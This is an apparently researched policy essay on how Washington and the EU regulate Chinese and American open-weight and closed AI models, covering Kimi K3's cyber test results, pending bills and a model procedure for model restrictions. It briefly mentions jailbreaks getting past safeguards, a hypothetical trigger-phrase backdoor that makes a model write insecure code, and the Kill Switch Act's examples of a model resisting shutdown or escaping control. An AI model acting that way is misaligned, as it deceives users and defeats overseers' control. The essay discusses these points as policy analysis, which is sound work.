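The US government has authority over Americans who use or host Chinese open-weight models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used a power over technology from foreign adversaries to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. A similar ban could apply to cloud companies that host Chinese models, which matters because the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters stored at about four bits each, according to its Hugging Face page. Its weights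 take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most users would have to rent access from a host, although a foreign intelligence service or a rich criminal group could run its own copy.

### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testing institutes released their joint assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July.

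| Model | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Exploit development (ExploitBench) | Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for cyberattack in June | 91.2% | 24% | 11 |
| Leading American models | 92.6% (Fable 5), 94.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 76.2% on average | 28.5 on average |

The science scores, which come from Moonshot, suggest that the models were about equal in general knowledge, but this test no longer separates good models. Kimi K3's lead over Fable 5 is about two of the test's 198 questions, and an older model was handling some of Fable 5's requests.

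The differences are much larger in the cyber scores, which come from the two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it on 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

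AISI has estimated that open-weight models trail the closed leaders by four to seven months on cyber tasks, The Decoder reported. The results from The Last Ones fit that estimate. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July, close to the 16 that Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged with the same maximum budget. Kimi K3 is therefore a reasonable comparison for Opus 4.6 on this test, but not for the models that the government restricted in June.

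The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model did well on short exercises, including forging certificates and exploiting browsers, and Irregular found it particularly good at turning partial access into a complete attack. Anyone who saw only the short exercises might conclude that the gap had closed.

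The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was better at science than at hacking. A closed model that refuses to write exploits gives developers who train on its outputs few examples to learn from. If this is right, American safeguards were limiting the cyber abilities of Chinese models as well as American ones.

Moonshot deliberately limited the hacking abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice exercises. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, so it failed twice as often. It still did better than its predecessor.

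Leaving knowledge out of a model protects against misuse better than training the model to refuse, because a user has to add the missing skill rather than just remove the refusals. Someone with enough data and computing power can still train the skill back in. Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that push cyber capability past the existing frontier, so each closed model that advances that frontier raises the level of capability Moonshot is willing to publish.

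### Limits on official use

Governments acted first against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan banned its products from government systems within weeks, and Texas banned them from state-owned devices. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. These measures were mainly a response to DeepSeek's own app and website, which send users' data to China.

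Two proposals in the US Congress would go further, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. It has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
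- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would make the Defense Department ban models associated with ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also cover "derivative models", which other companies have made by fine-tuning, distilling or merging a banned one.

Neither had become law when Zhou wrote in mid-October. Reuters revealed in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

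### The July debate

Kimi K3's release revived a discussion in Washington about keeping American businesses away from Chinese models. Officials were considering procurement limits, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure rather than an outright ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List. ChinaTechNews wrote that this would effectively block American access to their technology, but the list controls what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading published weights sends it nothing. A listing might therefore work mainly by scaring cautious businesses away from the models.

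The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They also said that closed models can fail or be breached too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They conceded that developers can't control weights once released and that modified copies are hard to trace. They did not mention China, though they warned that early restrictions could push innovation overseas.

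By 2 August the letter had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Willison, a software developer, thought the signatories' worry about a ban was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. Many of them also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Amazon rents those chips out. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, but its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

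Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate position in late July, denying that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He described two dangers. An authoritarian government could build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, perhaps without ever releasing the model. Criminals or terrorists could also misuse a model, and he thought open-weight models were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, wherever they came from. He argued that a ban on use by American businesses would address neither danger, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

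Anthropic instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He warned that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if testing slowed free competitors, while the signatories would benefit if nobody tested open models at all. But Anthropic's proposal has the advantage of using tests to determine how dangerous a model is. Its main weakness is that it would be hard to enforce, since testing would have to be global and include China, as Amodei acknowledged.

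### The American exemption and the European one

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has no provisions specific to open weights. It defines a covered model by its cyber capability, so a powerful open-weight model could qualify. But the order's procedure suits closed models better because it assumes an early release to "trusted partners", and a company that publishes its weights to everyone at once skips that stage.

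In August, officials limited the framework to closed-source models, sources told Axios. At the briefing on 4 August, officials said this limit also exempted Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework depends on cooperation, so it could not have bound Chinese developers anyway. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued that it was never suited to models like Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

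That explanation does not cover American open-weight developers, who could have volunteered their models as OpenAI did. Testing before release is also more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones, because nobody can reverse an open release to correct a mistake. Exempting open-weight models gives developers a way to avoid review by publishing their weights.

The White House may have noticed the problem. Nine days after the briefing, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not check whether its definition had changed.

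The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption for open models. If a developer releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Wherever it is based, the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

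The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual estimate it would cross the EU's computing threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Its developer, Moonshot, would then have to meet the same requirements for testing, incident reporting and risk reduction as OpenAI or Anthropic.

The EU's rule is better at treating equally risky models alike because it removes the exemption for the most dangerous ones. Enforcing it equally is harder. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but copies already on people's computers will keep working, and a company with no staff or sales in Europe may ignore a fine.

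| | Closed American model | American open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Washington stop its release? | Possibly, through export controls | Possibly, before publication | No |
| Can anyone recall it? | Yes | No | No |
| August framework, as officials described it | Covered if state-of-the-art and a security risk | Exempt | Exempt |
| Proposed ban on Pentagon use | No, unless derived from a listed company's model | No, unless derived from a listed company's model | Yes, if from a listed company |
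| EU duties for systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What followed by December

US officials continued to look for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them. In November the Treasury and a White House office discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Two House committee chairmen had already begun an investigation and written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. American demand for Chinese models remained strong. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese.

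The firmest action was a rule that the Commerce Department's export bureau issued in mid-November to stop Chinese companies from getting round chip controls by renting computers in other countries (BIS, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their users, and chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, face extra licensing, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, open or closed, but it does nothing about Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

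On 3 December the administration met six American companies that had signed a pledge in September to strengthen internal oversight of their models. The companies committed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Two of the six, Meta and Nvidia, publish open-weight models, so the pledge fills part of the gap that the August exemption left. Chinese developers have made no matching commitment to Washington.

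### Is it unfair to restrict only the closed model?

Critics argue that restrictions on closed models are pointless if an attacker can download an equally good model. The attacker switches to that model, while honest customers lose a product and the developer loses sales. The restrictions may even increase the danger, because the attacker moves from a service that screens requests to a model such as Kimi K3, which doesn't block work on exploits.

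This argument works only where an equal model exists. It was fairly strong for the specific flaws Amazon reported, since Anthropic's retest found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could also identify them. It was weak for exploitation in general, where even the newer Kimi K3 performed far below the leading American models.

If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, withholding a closed model may give defenders about that long to repair their systems before attackers can download something similar. After that, officials need a new reason to keep the closed model off the market. The June controls lasted 18 days, well within this period.

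Defenders of different treatment reply that officials can enforce rules on a closed model because its developer can ban an attacker's account, repair a safeguard and hand over records that help to identify who was responsible. Nobody can do this for a copy of an open-weight model running on a criminal's own server. Defenders add that failing to control open-weight and foreign models is no reason to leave closed American ones unregulated, just as a city that can't stop people from buying knives abroad may still regulate its own shops.

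These differences mostly make the closed model safer. They can justify different methods, such as monitoring for a closed model and stricter testing before release for an open one, but not a heavier overall burden on the closed model when the two are equally capable. They also don't explain why the August framework didn't cover American open-weight models, since officials could have asked the developers for access before they published the weights.

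The complaint of unfairness is stronger when the other model is also American. The government can't be blamed for not withdrawing Kimi K3, because it had no way to do so. But if Meta published a model as capable of cyberattacks as Fable 5 and officials did not even ask to test it, they would be choosing to treat the two developers differently.

### What country of origin can measure

Whether a Chinese model leaks data depends mainly on where it runs. An official who types a secret into DeepSeek's app sends it to servers in China, where the government can demand it, but using the same model on an American server avoids this. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate. Banning every model of Chinese origin is therefore much broader than the danger requires, since a ban on Chinese-hosted services addresses it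 directly.

A Chinese model may still pose some risk after a company downloads it and runs it on its own equipment, as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, has argued. A developer could, for example, train a model to write insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase, and testers might never find the trigger. An American developer could do the same, but a government has better reason to distrust a company that a rival state can give orders to. For sensitive official work, where hidden sabotage could do serious harm and other models are available, a government can reasonably exclude a model because of where it comes from.

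Censorship is more closely tied to origin, because China requires public AI services to follow the Communist Party's political line. Developers train the censorship into the weights, so downloaded copies are censored too. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did. That is a good reason not to use them for teaching history or briefing diplomats, but it doesn't show whether they can break into a network. Open weights also allow other developers to reduce the censorship. In 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that the original avoided.

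A model's country of origin is a poor measure of its dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 the most capable hacking models were American, so a rule based on nationality would have restricted the Chinese model Kimi K3 but not stronger American ones. American models can also have weak safeguards. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 very cheap to jailbreak. Officials have also accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of acquiring banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. If true, these accusations may justify penalties, but they concern how Moonshot built the model rather than how much harm it can do.

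The Senate's proposal shows that a rule based on origin can treat equally risky models differently. Cursor's Composer 2 is an American product built on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model, so the Pentagon would probably have to exclude it as a derivative, regardless of what Cursor had changed or how well it did in tests. A model with the same abilities and faults that wasn't built on a Chinese one would remain eligible.

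## What would consistent oversight require in practice?

Consistent oversight requires a procedure that officials follow for every developer. It needs published criteria, a single trigger, a check of comparable models already on sale, written reasons, graded remedies, time limits, an appeal and a public record. Two House bills would establish several of these, but neither would require officials to test a competitor's model when they restrict a developer's model. That test could have changed the outcome in June more than any other step.

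### The harms of uneven treatment

Fable 5's users lost access within hours on a Friday night. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to plan for more withdrawals like this, either by using open models they can own or by avoiding the newest models. Using open models moves customers to software that nobody monitors. Tech Brew reported that critics expected tighter control of American models to push companies towards less restricted Chinese ones, and that Alex Stamos had called the suspension an "own goal". There is little evidence yet that companies switched for this reason. Chinese models were popular with American customers in October, but low prices could also explain that.

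Release dates came to depend on negotiation. To get its models back, Anthropic made commitments that included coordinating future launches with the government, according to the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, and there was no published test that the model had to pass. On the day the preview opened, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release. A company that doesn't know the requirements has to satisfy particular officials, which favours whoever has the best access to them. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) noted that some developers had made sizeable donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions. The donations aren't evidence that any model was treated differently because of them, but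 outsiders can't rule it out without written criteria.

Only a handful of companies were present when officials explained the August framework, a source told Nolan. Some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, though nobody has yet measured any lost sales.

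Allies had a more concrete grievance. On 26 June the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported, but the foreign defenders whom Anthropic had vetted for the same programme remained cut off. When Fable 5 returned, it was still unclear whether the EU would join the programme, according to The Decoder. Six months is too short to know whether the episode permanently damaged relations with allies, as some commentators say, but AISI's reported loss of access to new models in September probably strained them further.

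Uneven treatment may also penalise developers for candour. Anthropic warned officials in the spring about what Mythos Preview could do, and its models were the first the government restricted. If a jailbreak report can get a product taken off the market, developers have less reason to invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks, as Anthropic did when it opened a reporting programme for Fable 5 on 30 June. The largest developers have nevertheless kept disclosing risks, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers did start withholding findings, that would be the most serious effect and the hardest to detect.

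### Eight requirements and their costs

When a regulator publishes its criteria, developers know before launch which abilities, with which safeguards, will lead to a restriction. Published criteria also make favouritism harder and let customers judge how likely a product is to become unavailable. The main drawback is that developers will aim to stay just below the threshold, which a regulator can limit by publishing its method but keeping the test tasks secret. Criteria also go out of date. The main oversight bill in Congress, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the official in charge may raise that figure but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the law will stop covering some capable models, and only Congress could change it to include them again.

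A single trigger for all developers would open a case after the same kind of event, whoever made the model. In June, a call from Amazon opened the case, but no published rule would have required officials to open a similar one if a researcher had called about GPT-5.5. A good trigger would combine a capability level with a credible report that somebody has bypassed the safeguards. It would also need a severity test, because an agency as small as CAISI couldn't investigate every jailbreak.

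Checking comparable models addresses unequal treatment most directly. When a report arrives about one model, testers try the same prompts on others already on sale, so that officials don't mistake an industry-wide weakness for one company's fault. A quick first check could run ten prompts 20 times each on five models, for a total of 1,000 runs. If a prompt fails in all 20 attempts on a model, its true success rate there is probably below 14%, since a higher rate would produce 20 straight failures less than 5% of the time. That is enough to tell a technique that works on every model tested from one that works on only one. It doesn't prove the other models are safe, because different wording may succeed on them.

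The check should include any models made by the company that sent the report. A company then couldn't use a warning to hurt a rival without having its own models checked too, although some companies might decide not to report real dangers for the same reason. Testing takes time, so it should run alongside an emergency measure and not delay it.

Officials who write down and date their reasons when they make a decision can't change the justification later. The government's reasons for keeping Fable 5 offline changed during June, and with a written statement Anthropic would have known on the first day what it had to fix. But a full account takes time to write and might teach attackers the technique. The FRONTIER Act therefore accepts a preliminary explanation for a short order and requires full factual findings for a longer one.

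Graded remedies help regulators keep their response proportionate to the problem. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists several steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving operations that depend on it to an earlier version. A narrow jailbreak would normally justify disabling one capability. Having more options also makes unequal treatment easier, because officials could slow one company's model and shut down another's over the same flaw. A regulator can limit this by deciding in advance which step applies at each level of severity. Officials may also use mild steps too often because they seem to do little harm.

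Time limits on orders that take a product offline reduce the pressure to bargain. Without an end date, a company will concede more each week, whether or not the concessions make anyone safer. Some dangers outlast any limit, so officials need the power to renew an order based on new evidence. Reviews before release also need time limits. The Brennan Center pointed out that the June executive order leaves open what happens if officials and the developer still disagree when the 30 days end.

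An appeal corrects mistakes of fact, but it takes time and exposes evidence. If an order were suspended as soon as the developer appealed, a dangerous model could return to the market before the appeal was decided. Both House bills keep the order in force during an appeal unless a court decides otherwise.

A public record lets outsiders compare cases. It has to include decisions not to act, because unequal treatment usually consists of acting in one case and not in another. A list of orders alone would have included Fable 5 in June but not GPT-5.5. Publishing an open case could point attackers to a flaw or damage a company that has done nothing wrong, so each entry should stay private until the flaw is repaired or a set deadline passes.

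### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who could restrict a model | What officials must show | How the developer could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In court |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | A present or impending risk on the same scale | Hearing at the department, then a court once the order is final |
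| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Secretary | That a serious incident has occurred | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Center for American Progress plan | The executive branch, temporarily | Left to Congress | In court, with a possible override by Congress |
| Voluntary testing only | Nobody, through the testing process | Nothing | Not needed |

Anthropic has called for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers," but the rules in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A small company with an equally dangerous model would be exempt. Among the covered models, Anthropic wanted the government to have legal power to block dangerous ones, with safeguards against misuse of that power.

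Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the judge would owe the department no deference and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

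Having to convince a judge first is a strong protection against favouritism, and Anthropic could have shown that judge its tests of GPT-5.5. But the draft bill might not have prevented the June order. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the blocking power would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. His statement appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could still send a private letter like the one in June.

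The FRONTIER Act has the most complete procedure of the proposals. Each emergency order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and a final order after 90 unless the Secretary makes a new finding. At a hearing, the developer may see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts could set aside a final order as arbitrary, so a developer could argue that the government had treated similar cases differently. Developers can ordinarily make that argument against agency decisions, but Congress has removed it for export controls.

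The bill still has three gaps:

- A developer generally can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final one replaces it. The exception is for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, so a claim that officials were punishing the company's speech might have to wait.
- Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes these orders as the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cited a different ground, such as access by foreign spies, might avoid the procedure altogether.
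- The bill is unclear about comparisons with other models. Its definition of weapon-related risk covers only help that "is not publicly available", which might let a developer point to a competitor's product. A separate exclusion for publicly accessible information ignores anything that comes only from another foundation model.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the AI Kill Switch Act as a way to slow or stop systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill allows an order to do so only after an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, escaping control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer did not intend. This makes it harder for officials to act on a hunch, but they may have to wait for harm. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The bill might therefore not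 cover the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, because the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The Kill Switch Act has the best list of graded remedies but sets no expiry date for its orders. If the Secretary doesn't answer a developer's petition within five days, the petition fails. The bill gives some protection to companies that disclose their own violations, because officials must consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine. It would give the work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which by June had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. An agency that can barely handle one case will struggle to also test comparable models.

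*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, offers a plan that is less detailed but would close the loophole for export controls. It calls for disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress whenever an administration restricts a model, whatever legal power it uses and whether the model is open or closed. The paper accepts that a president may need a temporary power to act. The main danger it describes is that, under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model and release a competitor's in which his family had invested. Court review could help within weeks, but a congressional override would rarely arrive in time to end an order as short as June's.

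Opponents of preclearance fear that any power to approve models will grow. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argued in May that an official who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, at first over weapons and later over political speech. He cited China, where a requirement to register algorithms turned into a licensing system. He preferred voluntary tests, which need no new law and which CAISI would run a few weeks before release.

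Anthropic's June commitments support his point about leverage. But officials already had voluntary testing then and bypassed it with an export order. A purely voluntary system treats developers consistently only if the law also limits the compulsory powers officials can use instead.

Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and the Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends in January, when unpassed bills expire. Anthropic's draft has not become a bill, and the company has promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

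As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to this and to the lack of a whistleblower channel in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan outlined a revised version in November that would let stricter state laws survive, but had not released the text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

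Democrats will control the new Congress with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that both parties will support some rules for frontier models but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

### The case for discretion

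Officials have good reasons to want discretion. A rule written in the spring around AISI's simulated corporate network would have been obsolete by December. Thezvi also argues that officials should take a dangerous model down before debating the decision, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He wants them to have a formal power to do this, which developers could quickly challenge in court. His argument justifies acting before a hearing, but officials could still give reasons and test competitors' models in the following days.

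Developers can game the criteria. If the rules list tasks that a model must not perform, a company can block those and leave similar ones available. One answer is to let officials act on a danger that the criteria missed, provided they write down why and promptly add the danger to the criteria. The same rule would then apply to later developers, although the first would have had no warning.

Some evidence has to stay secret. If officials had intelligence about the Chinese group that reportedly accessed an Anthropic model, explaining how they got it could have exposed a source. In a closed-door review, a judge or a panel with security clearances reads the evidence while the developer sees a summary. When companies are competitors, the panel can also compare their confidential test results without showing either company the other's.

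Closed review is weaker when the panel hears only from the government. If officials hand over only the file on Fable 5, the reviewers have nothing to compare it with. The government should therefore have to submit its tests of comparable models or explain why it has none. A lawyer with a security clearance could argue the developer's side. The public would still have to trust the panel, which is a drawback when people suspect political favouritism.

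Another compromise is to publish the reasons later. If the Commerce Department had explained the June order in September, Anthropic's customers would still have lost 19 days of service, but the next developer would have had a precedent to cite. The delay needs a fixed end date, because officials will often find a reason to wait longer. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to describe and justify any redaction in a published order, but it does not require publication of a provisional order.

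A regulator with few testers may also have to act on one model first. It can still treat models equally if it starts with the most dangerous one and soon reaches the others. Starting with Fable 5 was defensible because its underlying model was better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. Never testing GPT-5.5 with the same prompts would be much harder to defend.

How much discretion to allow also depends on who will use it. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also by thezvi, reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency powers. But he thought this might make sense if one distrusted the president, since emergency powers are the easiest to abuse. Weaker powers would let officials do less in a real emergency. A strong power with a short time limit and a compulsory comparison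 would reduce the scope for abuse while still letting officials act the same day.

### The June case under the full procedure

Suppose all eight requirements had been in force when Amazon contacted officials. The timetable is invented, but it fits what the government and Anthropic were able to do.

1. Thursday 11 June. Officials record Amazon's warning. They ask for the prompts, the model's answers, the success rate and a list of any other models Amazon tried.
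2. Friday 12 June, morning. They apply the trigger. Fable 5's underlying model is above the capability level, and somebody has got past its safeguards, so they open a case. They have no report of a failure in Mythos 5's access controls, so its vetted partners keep it. If intelligence about a Chinese group concerns Mythos 5, that becomes a separate case with its own reasons.
3. Friday afternoon. Anthropic receives the evidence in writing and has 24 hours to reply or propose a repair. If Amodei still refuses to act, the record shows exactly what he refused.
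4. Friday evening. Officials order a temporary measure with written reasons and a limit of 14 days. Fable 5 sends requests to analyse code for security flaws to an older model and keeps its other functions.
5. The weekend. Testers try Amazon's prompts on GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and Amazon's own models. They also try to extend the technique from finding flaws to writing harder exploits.
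6. Monday 15 June. Officials compare the results and decide what to do about each model. Anthropic can ask for a hearing that week.
7. After the repair. The government publishes the decisions on all the models it tested, including those it left alone.

The largest change would have come at the fourth step, where most of Fable 5's users would have kept the product while Anthropic trained the single safety filter that, as Tom's Hardware noted, ended the actual standoff. A temporary block would have been cruder than that filter and frustrated more programmers, but it would have affected far fewer people than a complete shutdown.

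Monday's decision would have depended on the tests:

| Result of the tests | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models give the same help, which poses little danger | Stays on sale; its developer may repair the flaw | Same |
| Both models give the same help, and officials consider it dangerous | Restricted | Restricted in the same way |
| Only Fable 5 gives dangerous help | Restricted until Anthropic repairs it | Stays on sale |
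| The results are unclear | Temporary measure continues until its deadline | Further tests by the same deadline |

Anthropic's own retest points to the first row. The second row would have required officials to restrict GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and probably many other coding assistants, while Kimi K2.7 remained available to anyone with a copy. Faced with that list, officials might have concluded that the finding was less serious than it first looked. If they still believed it was dangerous, fairness would have required them to act against OpenAI too.

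Officials might even have opened a case against GPT-5.5 before Fable 5's release, because AISI's testers had already got past its safeguards. They could have done so if they had based the capability threshold on AISI's expert tasks, on which GPT-5.5 did well. If they had based it on the ability to write difficult exploits, GPT-5.5 would probably have stayed below the threshold. Either choice is defensible, but officials would have had to make it before they knew whose model it would affect.

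The procedure would have made GPT-5.6's launch date more predictable without changing it much. A 30-day review starting with Altman's White House talks in early June would have ended in early July, close to the actual launch, and OpenAI could have told its customers the latest date a month ahead. Officials who wanted to choose the first customers would have had to publish their criteria, and a small security firm could have applied to be one of them.

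The bills would have produced quite different results in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have had to claim that Fable 5 threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, which would have been hard to justify from a few software flaws that other models could also find. If he had made the claim anyway, his provisional order could have lasted until 27 July, four weeks longer than the real controls. Congress would have received a copy within three days, and the public would have seen the reasons for lifting the order but not necessarily the order itself. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials probably could not have ordered anything, because nobody had reported the kind of incident the bill covers.
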